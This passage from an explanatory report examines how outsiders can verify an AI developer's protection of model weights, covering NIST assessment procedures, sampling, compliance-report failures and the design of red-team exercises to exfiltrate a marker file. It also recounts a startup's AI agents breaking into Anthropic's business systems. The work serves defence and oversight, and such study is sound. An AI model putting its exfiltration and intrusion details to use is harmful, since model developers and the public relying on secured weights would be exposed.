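In the last row, the chance that a random sample includes one particular account is the sample size divided by 3,000, so a 95% chance requires a sample of 2,850. An assessor checking that many accounts might as well check all 3,000.

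People can't do this by hand very often, but software can. A script can list every account that has permission to read the weights, compare the list with the 40 approvals and report any difference. Because the script checks every account, there is no sampling error, and running it again the next day takes almost no effort. FedRAMP allows representative samples but notes that many modern cloud services with effective automation don't need them. NIST has a series of publications on automating the assessment of most security controls in its catalog. NIST summarizes the method as turning the determination statements into "defect checks", which are tests for specific faults that software can run.

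An automated check of every account can still miss faults. For the developer with 600 researchers, the script would report 40 accounts with permission, 40 approvals and no faults, because it checks only direct permissions and the weakness is in what training jobs can do. It would also accept an approval that should never have been given, because software can't easily judge whether someone needs the weights for their work. A good assessment of AC-6 would therefore combine this check with a close study of a few accounts, including the service accounts.

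Both the sample and the script depend on an accurate and complete list of accounts. If the developer picks the 60 accounts, the arithmetic above doesn't apply. If its list omits an old research cluster, the assessor learns nothing about the accounts on that cluster, even after checking every name. The verifier should get the list directly from the systems that grant access and compare it with other records, such as the logs of who read the weights. If an account appears in the logs but not on the list, the verifier has a reason to distrust the list.

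### Recording the findings and writing the report

For each determination statement, the assessor records either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". A finding of "satisfied" means the result is fully acceptable for the part of the control that the statement covers. The finding does not cover the other parts, so a developer can receive "satisfied" for holding every review on schedule even if 600 people still have access.

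"Other than satisfied" is harder to interpret. Ross and Pillitteri write that it may indicate a problem, or may mean that the assessor couldn't get enough information to decide. A developer that refuses to show its emergency access records can therefore get the same finding as one whose records reveal a weakness. The finding also doesn't measure severity. One forgotten account and an open route to the weights for 600 researchers would both be "other than satisfied". Outsiders need the assessor's explanation as well as the finding, and a count of findings is of little use to them.

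After the assessment, the organization decides which risks to fix and which to accept. In a federal agency, the authorizing official answers for that decision. An AI developer could accept a risk from its training system because fixing it would slow research, and outsiders might never learn of that decision.

The catalog's control on assessments, CA-2, requires a report of the results. FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring (CA)* reproduces the control, which lets the organization specify who receives the results. FedRAMP requires the cloud companies it certifies to send them to at least FedRAMP itself and the agencies that are customers.

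A final report may not show weaknesses that were fixed during the assessment. According to *800-53a*, the people responsible for a system may see the findings and fix some problems before the report is final, and the assessor then reassesses whatever they changed. Such prompt repairs are good for security. But suppose the developer fixes the weakness in its training system three days before the assessor finishes the report. The final finding could be "satisfied", although hundreds of researchers could read the weights until that week. If the developer's claim covers the previous six months, the earlier finding is the one that matters. Outsiders should therefore ask for the initial findings and the date of each repair.

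### What the organization can decide for itself

By this point, the organization may have decided what to include in the security plan, how to fill in the blanks, which methods to use, how deep to look and how many items to check. NIST calls adapting the procedures to a particular system "tailoring".

The procedures give assessors a lot of discretion over what evidence to use. The lists of things to examine, people to interview and mechanisms to test carry the instruction "select from". Ross and Pillitteri write that there is no expectation about how many methods or items an assessor needs, and that organizations can decide what is enough to support a claim of compliance. An assessor could judge AC-6 from the policy, the approvals and two interviews, with no test, and still be following the procedure. This kind of assessment is cheaper than trying to get at the weights, and much less likely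 to produce an embarrassing result.

NIST has good reasons for this flexibility. Applying every method to every part of every control would take an enormous amount of work, much of it on things that hardly matter. Systems also differ, and NIST notes that an assessor may have to write test scripts for a particular operating system or application. A standard list of tests for office computers probably wouldn't have included submitting a training job to see what it could read.

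When NIST released the draft of Revision 5, it also warned against reducing assessments to checklists, pass-or-fail verdicts or paperwork for getting through an audit. An assessment is supposed to measure how well controls work and help the organization find and fix weaknesses. Outsiders have reason to share NIST's concern, because a company that knows the exact checklist can work on the listed items and neglect everything else.

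But flexibility helps an organization find its weaknesses only if it wants to find them. A developer that mainly wants a good report could review access every five years, have the assessor skim the policy, choose 20 well-kept accounts for the sample and leave out the research machines. It could then truthfully announce that an assessment under SP 800-53A had found every determination statement satisfied, just as an honest developer with excellent security could.

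NIST recognizes that too much freedom makes assessments hard to compare, so it describes consistency as an important consideration alongside flexibility and offers its procedures as a common starting point. *800-53a* adds that the quality of the results depends on how sound the reasons were for choosing the methods and what to assess. An outsider can therefore expect a written reason if the assessor tested nothing. The developer's preference isn't a good reason.

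### What outsiders should fix in advance

The remedy is for someone who needs convincing to make the important choices before the assessment begins. Customers can do this through a contract and regulators through a rule. For read access to weights, they might settle the following:

| Choice | What a developer could choose | What an outsider could require |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Storage of the master copies | Every system that stores or runs the weights |
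| Access reviews | Every five years | Every three months, and whenever someone changes jobs |
| Method | Documents and interviews | Tests of every known way to read the weights |
| Depth | Basic | Comprehensive for the software that grants access |
| Coverage | 20 accounts that the developer picks | All accounts by software, plus a close study of accounts that the assessor picks |
| Timing | Announced well ahead | Some checks without warning |
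| Results | Final findings only | Initial and final findings, with reasons |

The three-month interval is only an example. A developer whose staff change projects every few weeks may need to review access more often, and one with five approved readers could review it less often.

An outside body such as FedRAMP can fill in NIST's blanks, but it can also stop doing so. *AC-6(7) Review of User Privileges (M)(H)*, the software vendor Cloudaware's copy of FedRAMP's requirements for high-security systems, has both blanks in the control on access reviews filled in. Companies must review the access of all users with privileges at least once a year. FedRAMP's current online catalog, *Access Control (AC)*, leaves both blanks empty. Someone who reads in 2026 that a cloud company satisfied AC-6(7) should therefore ask how often the company reviews access and whose access it reviews.

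FedRAMP still decides how often controls must be assessed. Companies in its Classes C and D, which have the longest lists of controls, must have AC-6 independently assessed every year if they use the certification based on NIST's catalog. AC-6(7) isn't on the yearly list, so assessors must check access reviews only once every three years, although FedRAMP recommends assessing all the controls each time. Any control with a negative finding must be included in the next assessment. Outsiders could apply that last rule to AI developers, so that a developer can't drop a control from the assessment plan because it failed.

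The catalog already contains a way to ask for harder tests. Under an optional addition to CA-2, called CA-2(2), an organization selects special assessments and decides whether to announce them. The options include testing by a malicious user, an assessment of insider threats, and an assessment of data leakage or loss. All three are relevant to stolen weights. FedRAMP requires CA-2(2) only for Class D and leaves the selection to the company. An outsider could specify an unannounced data leakage assessment on the systems that hold the weights. (The catalog deals with penetration tests separately, under CA-8.)

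Settling everything in advance would bring back the checklist that NIST warns against. Outsiders can avoid this by fixing a minimum and letting the assessor add to it. An assessor who becomes suspicious of the training system should be able to spend a week on it without the developer's permission. The developer should need the outsiders' agreement to drop anything. The assessor should also keep some details secret, such as which accounts are in the sample. The developer can know that someone will study 30 accounts closely, but if it knows which 30, it can tidy those and leave the rest.

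The outsider needs comprehensive checks only for the controls that block a route to the weights. Basic checks are enough for the rest. Comprehensive checks of hundreds of controls would be expensive, and developers would be right to object to paying for them.

### Independent assessors

Fixing the plan doesn't help much if the assessors want a particular result, so a second optional addition to CA-2, CA-2(1), requires them to be independent. NIST's discussion, as reprinted in *CA*, defines independence as impartiality. Assessors must be free of actual or perceived conflicts of interest over building, running or managing the system, or over judging its controls. They can't assess their own work or act as the organization's managers or employees. The engineer who designed the developer's access system therefore can't assess it. An outside firm that wants the developer to hire it again next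 year also has a conflict of interest, though it is less obvious.

CA-2(1), which calls for independent assessors, applies only if an organization selects it or someone else requires it. FedRAMP requires it for Classes B, C and D, but the draft standard for SL5 doesn't. Developers can also use the same procedures to assess themselves, so outsiders who want independent assessors have to ask for CA-2(1) by name.

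They should also ask what the assessor was free to do. FedRAMP lets assessors advise a company on improving its security during the assessment, unless this is likely to compromise their objectivity. An assessor who suggested how the developer should configure its training system and then assessed the result would come close to checking their own work. Independence also doesn't give the assessor control over the assessment plan. An impartial firm hired to compare 20 accounts with a list of approvals will make that comparison accurately, but it won't submit a training job.

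## How reliable clean compliance reports have been

Researchers, investigators and intruders have found serious weaknesses in some organizations that had already passed a security assessment. Nobody knows how common this is. We can't calculate a failure rate from the public cases because the news covers break-ins at certified companies but not the years without one.

The cases do help explain why clean reports mislead. Sometimes the assessor missed something that better tests could have found. Other assessments left out the systems that mattered, or were accurate when written but had since gone out of date, and better tests would not have fixed either problem.

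### An online shop built to fail

The closest evidence to a controlled experiment comes from the payment card industry (PCI), which requires every business that handles card data to meet its Data Security Standard. Most online shops show compliance by filling in a questionnaire and passing a scan every three months, in which a scanning company's software probes the shop's website from outside. Because the scans test the website itself, they might be more reliable than a review of documents.

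Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built a working online shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect from outside. The card industry's rules require a shop to fix 26 of those 29 before it can pass. The researchers ordered scans from six companies, four of them on the industry's approved list. For each company, they fixed only what it required and ordered another scan, repeating this until the shop passed.

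| Scanning company | Flaws detected at first (of 29) | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 21 | 7 |
| Approved | 16 | 15 |
| Approved (two companies using the same scanner) | 17 | 18 |
| Not approved | 16 | 20 |
| Not approved | 7 | 25 |

All six certified a shop with major flaws. None noticed that customers could send their passwords over an unencrypted connection, or that an attacker could type commands for the shop's database into login forms.

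Some companies also passed the shop despite flaws they had found. All six saw that anyone on the internet could reach the database, which should have been an automatic fail, but only two required a fix. A bank that saw only the certificate couldn't have known whether the shop had 7 flaws left or 25.

Rahaman and colleagues suspect that the problem is partly financial, since a strict scanning company may lose frustrated customers to a lenient one. The industry's council tries to prevent lenient scanning by testing each company on a website with planted flaws before approving it. The council told the researchers that it keeps changing the test so that companies can't learn the answers, and that it warns or removes companies after customers complain.

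The researchers also ran lighter tests on 1,203 live websites that take card payments, and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have made them fail a scan. This result is weaker than it looks because the researchers didn't confirm that the sites had passed a scan. They assumed most had, since banks require it. The most common flaw, on 63% of the sites, was loading code from other websites without checking it for tampering, which the researchers rated medium severity. More worryingly, 14% handled sensitive information without encryption.

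Software could verify a shop's answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the longest version of the questionnaire. The bank relies on the shop's honesty and competence for the rest, though the largest shops also need an on-site audit, which Rahaman and colleagues did not test.

Outsiders could test an AI developer's assessor in the same way, by planting a few known faults and checking whether the assessor reports them. One such fault could be an unapproved account that can read a dummy file stored beside the weights.

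### Full marks on a flawed standard

On-site audits have failed too. Auditors certified the US retailer Target under the card industry's standard in September 2013, and that November thieves stole the details of about 40 million cards. Because only two months had passed, it is more likely that the auditors missed a weakness or the standard didn't cover it than that the certificate had gone out of date.

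In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for security problems that would remain if an organization followed a standard to the letter. At least three researchers read each of three US standards line by line: the payment card industry's, the tax authority's rules for protecting tax data, and one for the electric grid. They dropped any problem they couldn't all agree on and still had 148, ranging from low to extremely high risk.

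Four compliance experts then checked 49 of these problems. They confirmed 36 from experience, called 10 plausible and rejected 3. One expert sat on the card industry's standards council and another had helped write the electricity standard, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problems. But the researchers had prioritized the riskiest problems when choosing the 49, and the experts might have rejected more of the others.

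Many of the problems came from vague wording, such as a requirement that didn't set a clear deadline or say who was responsible. A sensible security team might fill such gaps without thinking about it, but an auditor working from a checklist might not notice if the team hadn't. All four experts had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists.

Stevens and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that many organizations do their compliance work shortly before an audit and neglect it until the next one. The research also found that some have rebuilt their networks so that fewer systems fall within the audit. This can improve security, since a small, isolated system is easier to defend, but it can also leave the messy parts of the company outside the audit.

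### A stolen key in an authorized cloud

The case most like a theft of model weights is the theft of a cryptographic key from Microsoft. In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators link to the Chinese government used the key to read email at 22 organizations, and they downloaded about 60,000 messages from the US State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of government officials and industry experts that investigated major incidents.

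The hackers had a signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems use to create the digital passes that let people into their accounts. They could use it to make their own passes, and a second flaw made those passes work for essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations.

The intruders had entered Microsoft's Government Community Cloud (GCC), according to ProPublica. FedRAMP had authorized GCC for information of "moderate" impact, its middle category. So neither an independent assessment against NIST's catalog of controls nor a government review of that assessment had prevented the break-in.

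Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It stopped replacing such keys by hand that year, after a large outage, and had not finished a system to replace them automatically. Because the key was meant only for consumer accounts, someone assessing a government email service would probably have had little reason to ask about it.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that other large cloud companies had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. It recommended that NIST revise SP 800-53 to deal better with the systems that control logins to cloud services, and that the government update FedRAMP and create a way to hold special reviews after serious incidents. These recommendations suggest that the assessment was so narrow that a company could satisfy the existing controls and still be open to this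 attack.

State Department staff caught the hackers, which Microsoft's own monitoring had failed to do. The staff used an alert they had written themselves, based on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers on a more expensive plan. Microsoft then investigated 46 hypotheses, including a stolen key, a dishonest insider and a quantum computer. By March 2024 it still didn't know how or when the hackers had got the key, and it lacked the logs to find out.

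Microsoft said publicly in September 2023 that the key had probably leaked in a file recording a software crash. It soon realized that it had no evidence that the file contained the key, but didn't correct the statement for six months. Microsoft cooperated fully with the Board and told it that the errors were "not material", but the Board disagreed.

An AI developer that lost its weights would be in a worse position than Microsoft was. Microsoft could cancel the stolen key, and a customer could spot the hackers because they used it on Microsoft's own service. A thief with a copy of the weights would not need to access the developer's systems again. The developer's one advantage is that a limit on outbound traffic could slow the theft of weights, whereas a key is too small for such a limit to protect.

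### An authorization without the evidence

FedRAMP's handling of GCC High, a more secure version of the same cloud, should worry anyone who relies on a compliance label. ProPublica reconstructed the review, which began in 2020, from internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. The reviewers asked for diagrams showing where GCC High encrypted data as it moved between servers. After 480 hours of review and 18 detailed technical sessions with Microsoft, they still had not received what they asked for, and FedRAMP broke off the review in October 2023.

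A new director restarted the review in 2024. The new team finished reviewing only two of the product's many services, found basic problems with how Microsoft looked for and fixed software flaws, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on December 26. Agencies were allowed to use the product during the review, and several already did, so refusing authorization would have disrupted their work. FedRAMP added a cover report warning of unknown risks.

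Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation, fixed problems where possible and has met the conditions attached to the authorization. It also says FedRAMP never set a standard for the diagrams. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, didn't answer questions about GCC High, but said FedRAMP's job is to make sure agencies have enough information to judge the risk, and "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough".

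GCC High may be secure, but the reviewers didn't know whether it was, and someone who knew only that it was authorized would have taken that as good news about its security. An AI developer could be authorized in the same way if a government came to depend on its models before anyone had finished checking its security.

The independent assessors, Coalfire and then Kratos, both hired and paid by Microsoft, apparently had doubts as well. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that both firms had privately admitted it was difficult or impossible to get the information they needed. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share confidentially any criticism they were unwilling to put in their official reports. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully examine and stands by its assessment. Coalfire declined to comment, and Microsoft says it knows of no such private channel.

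If the reviewer's account is right, the official assessment was more favorable than the assessors' real opinion. An AI developer's official report may have the same problem, so an outsider who gets only that report could ask to speak to the assessors without the developer present.

### False scores and allegations of fraud

The cases so far can be explained without anyone lying, but self-assessment makes lying easier. US defense contractors have had to score themselves, on a scale from −203 to 110, against NIST SP 800-171, the requirements for private organizations that hold sensitive federal information. In March 2025, the US Justice Department announced that one contractor, MORSECORP, would pay $4.6 million to settle claims about its cybersecurity. The company had reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told it that the right score was −142, but it didn't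 correct the official record until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena.

Later in 2025, Georgia Tech agreed to an $875,000 settlement. The government alleged that the university had reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that didn't exist, and that the score didn't apply to the laboratory doing the defense work. The settlement didn't determine whether Georgia Tech was liable. If the allegation is true, the score was irrelevant to the laboratory's security, even if it was calculated correctly.

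An outside assessor makes deception harder but doesn't rule it out. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced an indictment, described in WSGR's *DOJ Indicts Former Senior Manager of Federal Contractor over Alleged Misrepresentations* (2026). According to ProPublica, prosecutors say a former Accenture employee hid weaknesses in a cloud platform from the company's outside assessors and told colleagues to conceal the "true state of the system" during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which says it reported the matter to the government.

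According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that sells software to automate compliance work, of fabricating evidence for two common kinds of security certification, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. The whistleblower also accused it of sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. Delve replied that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. Its founders publicly called the accusations a smear campaign built on "fabricated claims" and "cherry-picked screenshots", as The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported in April. The startup program Y Combinator has parted ways with the company. In May, Fortune (2026) still described the claims against Delve as allegations.

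Whatever the truth about Delve, its business shows that the work behind a certificate can be split among several parties. One company writes the software that collects the evidence, another signs the report, and the customer shows the report to people who have met neither. An outsider who receives an AI developer's certificate should find out who collected the evidence, since even an honest auditor may be relying on screenshots taken by someone else.

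### Evidence that certification helps

Some evidence does support certification. Since 2014 the UK government has backed a certification called Cyber Essentials, which covers firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user accounts and protection against malicious software. According to the government, organizations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims.

In a 2023 study, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to a security questionnaire with their record of incidents. Companies that reported hardening their systems, which mostly means switching off features and settings that attackers exploit, were less than a fifth as likely to have had an incident. Even unverified self-reports therefore seem to contain some information about security.

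Both figures are hard to interpret because companies choose whether to get certified or harden their systems, and those that do are probably more careful in other ways. Suppose careful companies made 8 claims per 1,000 a year and careless ones made 100. If only the careful ones got certified, certified companies would make 92% fewer claims even if certification had changed nothing. The controls probably have some effect, since they include updating software and block common attacks, but 92% is not a reliable estimate of the benefit.

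Certification could also help by prompting a company to fix flaws. In the experiment by Rahaman and colleagues, their shop had to fix a few of its 29 flaws to pass even the most lenient scan, and 22 to pass the strictest. So certification can make a company more secure even if the certificate is a poor guide to whether the company is secure. That is good for the company's customers, but less helpful to an outsider trying to decide whether a particular developer's weights are safe.

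### From ordinary crime to one valuable file

Insurance figures describe the attacks that insured companies usually face, most of which come from criminals who want money and don't much care which company they get it from. If a company has updated its software and secured its accounts, they can move on to one that hasn't. A state that wants a particular model can't switch targets, except perhaps to a rival developer with a similar model, so it will keep looking for a way in.

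How much protection a defense provides depends heavily on how many times an attacker tries. If a company's defenses stop 92% of separate attempts to break in, a criminal who tries once and gives up has an 8% chance of success. An attacker who makes 30 attempts has about a 92% chance that at least one will work (1 − 0.92^30). This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but real ones aren't, because a defense that stops the first may also stop the next 29. However, an intelligence agency can vary its methods, and may try bribing an engineer after a few emails fail.

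Claims data also leave out thefts that victims never discover. Ransomware attackers tell their victims about the attack because they want to be paid, but a spy who copies a file tries to avoid detection. Claims data therefore can't show whether the controls that reduce claims work just as well against spies or much less well.

A clean report on an AI developer is therefore most useful as evidence of protection against the least capable attackers on RAND's scale. If an independent assessor produced it and it covers the systems that hold the weights, it is fair evidence that somebody at the company is in charge of security and has dealt with common faults, which amateurs and opportunistic criminals rely on heavily. It is much weaker evidence of protection at SL4, where the attacker is an intelligence agency that has the resources to look for faults missing from the assessor's checklist.

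A bad report is useful at every level. A company can pass an assessment based mostly on documents without much difficulty, even if its security is not in order. If a developer fails such an assessment or refuses to be assessed, outsiders have good reason to doubt that its weights are safe even from criminals.

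## Penetration tests and red-team exercises aimed at the weights

A developer can pass a security assessment even if its weights are easy to steal, so outsiders have good reason to want testers to try stealing them. If the testers succeed under the conditions covered by the developer's security claim, the claim is false, however good its documentation. A failed attempt provides evidence about those testers and the attacks they tried, but outsiders need to be careful when inferring from it how a real thief would fare.

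### What CA-8 requires

NIST's CA-8 control requires an organization to run penetration tests but lets it choose which systems to test and how often. NIST recommends the control only for high-impact systems. According to NIST's discussion, which appears in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8 Mappings*, a test can show how well a system resists attackers "within specified constraints", which include the testers' time, resources and skills. A developer that announces only that testers failed to break in leaves out how much time, resources and skill they had.

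Under the standard method, testers start with full knowledge of the system, use it to list likely weaknesses, and then find out which ones an attacker could exploit. A real thief wouldn't start with this knowledge, but might spend a year gathering it. Before the test, all parties agree on rules of engagement, which set out what the testers may attack and how. NIST wants these rules to reflect the tools and methods of the attackers an organization expects to face.

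CA-8 has three optional additions. CA-8(1) requires independent testers, and *CA-8 Penetration Testing*, a copy of NIST's text, defines independence much as CA-2(1) does for assessors. Open Security Architecture, another copy of the catalog, marks this addition for high-impact systems. CA-8(2) requires red-team exercises but lets the organization choose which ones. CA-8(3) requires attempts to get past a building's physical entry controls, which matters here because someone could carry the weights out on a disk. NIST doesn't include CA-8(2) or CA-8(3) in any of its recommended sets of controls, so outsiders who want a developer to run these tests have to ask for them.

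An assessor who checks CA-8 under SP 800-53A determines whether the organization ran its tests as often as it said it would, on the systems it named. The finding doesn't depend on the test results, so a developer could get "satisfied" for CA-8 even if its testers managed to steal the weights.

NIST SP 800-53A also has an appendix on penetration testing. The appendix treats a test as the work of particular people at a particular time under agreed rules. Such a test can uncover weaknesses and indicate how much effort an attacker would need, but NIST doesn't regard it as a way to verify that a system is secure.

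### Designing an exercise around the weights

An ordinary penetration test produces a list of flaws, and it may be unclear whether any of them leads to the weights. A red-team exercise can settle this if the team's only goal is to get a marker file out of the developer's network. The marker is a harmless file that the developer stores exactly as it stores real weights.

The marker that the red team tries to steal has to resemble the weights in every way that affects a theft. It needs the same encryption, the same access rules and roughly the same size, because a limit on outbound traffic that would stop a terabyte could let a small file through. On inference servers, the weights are in memory while the model runs, so the verifier could run a worthless model as the marker instead of placing a file on disk. The verifier should make the marker and keep a copy, so that nobody can dispute whether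 the team got it. Few people at the developer should know which file is fake, because the security staff might otherwise guard it better than the real ones.

The other choices follow from the claim. In the earlier illustration, the claim was that ten professional criminals or corporate spies with several months and $1 million could not get the weights, even if one of them worked for the cloud company.

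| Choice | Setting for this claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | One team starts outside, and another starts with a cloud technician's access | The claim covers both attackers |
| Duration | Six months | A two-week test would miss a patient thief |
| Budget | Ten people and $1 million for each team | These are the resources in the claim |
| Forbidden methods | Violence, threats, bribing real employees, damaging live systems | Law and safety |
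| Who knows | A handful of people outside the security team | Defenders who expect a test are more alert |
| Detection | Scored, with the time of every alarm and response | Catching a thief halfway protects the weights, and noticing afterward doesn't |

The few people who know about the exercise need the power to stop it. They also need to be able to tell the security staff, if necessary, whether an intruder is a tester or a real thief.

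The result should include how much of the marker had left the network when the defenders stopped the team, not only whether they noticed. In the earlier example, a terabyte took just under 12 days to leave. If the defenders raise the alarm on the third day and cut the connection on the fourth, the team has about a third of the file, but if they raise it on the thirteenth day, the team has all of it.

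A successful exercise can itself put the real weights at risk, since a team that can reach the marker can probably reach the weights beside it. The rules should forbid the team to open or copy anything except the marker, and the verifier should record what the team does. The team's final report also needs careful protection because it explains how to steal the model.

### Five months inside a federal agency

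In July 2024, CISA, the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published a detailed account of a red-team exercise against a large civilian federal organization that it did not name. By law, CISA can look for weaknesses in federal systems without warning the agency that runs them. Its SILENTSHIELD program uses this power to simulate a long operation by a foreign state. The team aimed to take control of the organization's main network and find ways from there into other networks.

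The team entered two parts of the network by separate routes, took full control of each, and reached some of the organization's most sensitive servers, which had no noticeable extra protection. It then reached a computer at another federal organization.

The defenders did not detect the intrusion during this phase, even though the team began imitating less skilled attackers to get noticed once it had met its first goals. The phase ended after five months, when CISA told the security center about the intrusion. The center didn't appear to be investigating at that point.

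Staff and security software had noticed parts of the attack. The software caught several of the team's tools, but staff did not always read the alerts. System administrators spent weeks investigating strange network activity without the security center knowing, and the red team watched them and moved elsewhere. CISA had also told a few trusted people at the organization about one unpatched server soon after the team got in through it. The organization took more than two weeks to install the patch and never thoroughly investigated the affected servers.

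CISA found that the defenders were used to catching internal red teams, which relied on particular methods. When a new team used different methods, nearly all the defenders' alarms failed. An AI developer whose security staff catch every exercise may have the same problem, so outsiders should ask whether the same people always play the attacker.

One afternoon, a bug in the team's software produced 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic, and the organization's tools did not flag it as unusual. At 8 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 125 days, or about four months, to copy one terabyte of weights, which is less time than the team spent inside.

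SILENTSHIELD tested one organization in 2023, and most AI developers probably watch their networks more closely than that organization did. But the exercise does show how long a competent team can stay inside a large organization that has security software, security staff and a duty to meet federal standards. CISA then spent three more months helping the defenders improve, and the organization removed over 30% of its service accounts because it didn't need them.

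CISA can run a red-team exercise at a private company, including an AI developer, only if the company asks for one. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes an exercise that an organization running critical infrastructure had requested.

### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, news came out that Cathedral, a security startup, had used AI agents to attack Anthropic under a program that rewards outsiders for finding and reporting flaws. The attack resembled a red-team exercise, but without an agreed goal. Four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had founded Cathedral months earlier, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026).

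Cathedral says, in a draft report that the Washington Post reviewed, that its agents took less than 12 hours to find ways into Anthropic's internal systems. They got in through flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral concluded that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organizations.

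Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems. These contained business contacts at customers and partners and some basic user account records. Anthropic said the researchers did not reach Claude users' conversations, source code or model weights. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said the researchers had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software and failed. The 12 hours apparently don't include those days.

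An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company's monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us" and that the company cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. It informed federal officials and switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it (凤凰网, 2026, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统*).

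Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating what the intrusion meant for national security and of breaking the program's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it followed good research practice and accessed as little data as possible. Both companies have something to gain. Cathedral sells security tools to the government, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic has an interest in looking secure.

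Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the newspaper's request. According to 凤凰网, he thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He considered outside software that connects to a company's systems a risk everywhere, but thought Anthropic could have managed it better.

The intrusion is only weak evidence about the security of the weights. Nobody reached them, and Cathedral has not publicly claimed otherwise, but none of these accounts suggests that Cathedral was trying to reach them. It is also unclear from these accounts how many further barriers stood between the business systems and the weights. The evidence would have been stronger if Anthropic had put a marker file beside its weights and Cathedral had agreed to go after it.

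Details such as the failed direct attacks and the quick response favor Anthropic, but its monitoring flagged only "some" of the activity, and "the same day" might mean the day of the first alarm or the day Cathedral reported the flaws. Internal messages about advanced models could also help a thief decide which employee to approach next. In a planned exercise, someone would have recorded the time of each alarm, and the companies wouldn't need to argue about what the testers had disclosed.

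### How European banks do it

European regulators already oversee red-team exercises on the live systems of banks. In 2018 the European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks published a framework for these exercises, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming). Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms that the authorities select to undergo such tests, generally every three years. The law's term for these tests is "threat-led penetration tests", although they are closer to what security teams call red-team exercises.

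For each test, an outside intelligence firm first researches who is likely to attack that bank and how, and the testers then act out at least three scenarios based on the research. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks. A small control team at the bank knows about it, but the bank's defenders do not. The authority approves the scope, and its test manager follows the work. When the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working login, so that they can test the defenses further in. Afterward, the testers and defenders review the attack together, and the bank plans its repairs.

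DORA also requires the large banks that the ECB supervises directly to hire outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority agrees, but must hire outside testers for every third test.

At the end, the authority attests that the bank ran the test according to the rules. This lets authorities in other EU countries accept the test without repeating it. As with CA-8, a bank can meet the requirement even if the attackers got in.

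AI developers could copy most of this. The most valuable part is probably the authority's approval of the scope, because a developer then can't quietly leave out its research machines. Banks allow these attacks on live systems that move other people's money, and they manage the risk with a control team that can halt the test. A developer that considers such attacks too risky could do the same.

The legal duty and the threat intelligence would be harder to copy. DORA's testing duty applies to financial firms, so a regulator of AI developers would need either a similar law or the developers' consent. Intelligence firms know a good deal about how criminals attack banks, but hardly anyone has published details of a theft of model weights, so the scenarios would rest on more guesswork.

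### What a failed attack proves

Suppose three teams try to steal the marker and all fail. If their attempts were independent and each had a 63% chance of success, all three would fail about 5% of the time (0.37^3). So the verifier can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of success is no more than 63%. The same reasoning applies to a random sample of accounts that contains no faults.

In general, after *n* failures in a row, the highest success rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

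| Failed attempts in a row | Success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even if ten serious attempts to steal the weights all fail in testing, the true success rate could still be 26%. At that rate, a thief who tried three times would have about a 59% chance of getting the weights. Few companies would pay for as many as ten serious attempts.

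Real attempts also violate the table's assumptions, mostly in ways that make failed attempts less informative. If one good defense stops ten similar attempts, the verifier has learned little more than from a single attempt. If the developer fixes a weakness after the fourth attempt, the last six test a different system from the first four. The calculation also applies only to attackers like the testers, since the success rate might be 5% for a commercial team and 80% for an intelligence agency.

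The calculation ignores what people know about the team, which can make a failure more informative. If a team has reached its goal at nine of the last ten companies of similar size and security budget, its failure at the eleventh is fairly good evidence that this company is better protected than the others. A failure by a team with no record could just mean the team isn't very good. Outsiders should therefore ask for the testers' past results, including how often they have succeeded.

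### Why no ordinary team can confirm SL5

An SL5 attacker has roughly 1,000 people and $1 billion. The team in the example above has 1% of the people and 0.1% of the money. It would probably fail against a developer at SL5, but it might well fail against one at SL4 too, so an outsider can't use its failure to tell which of the two levels a developer has reached.

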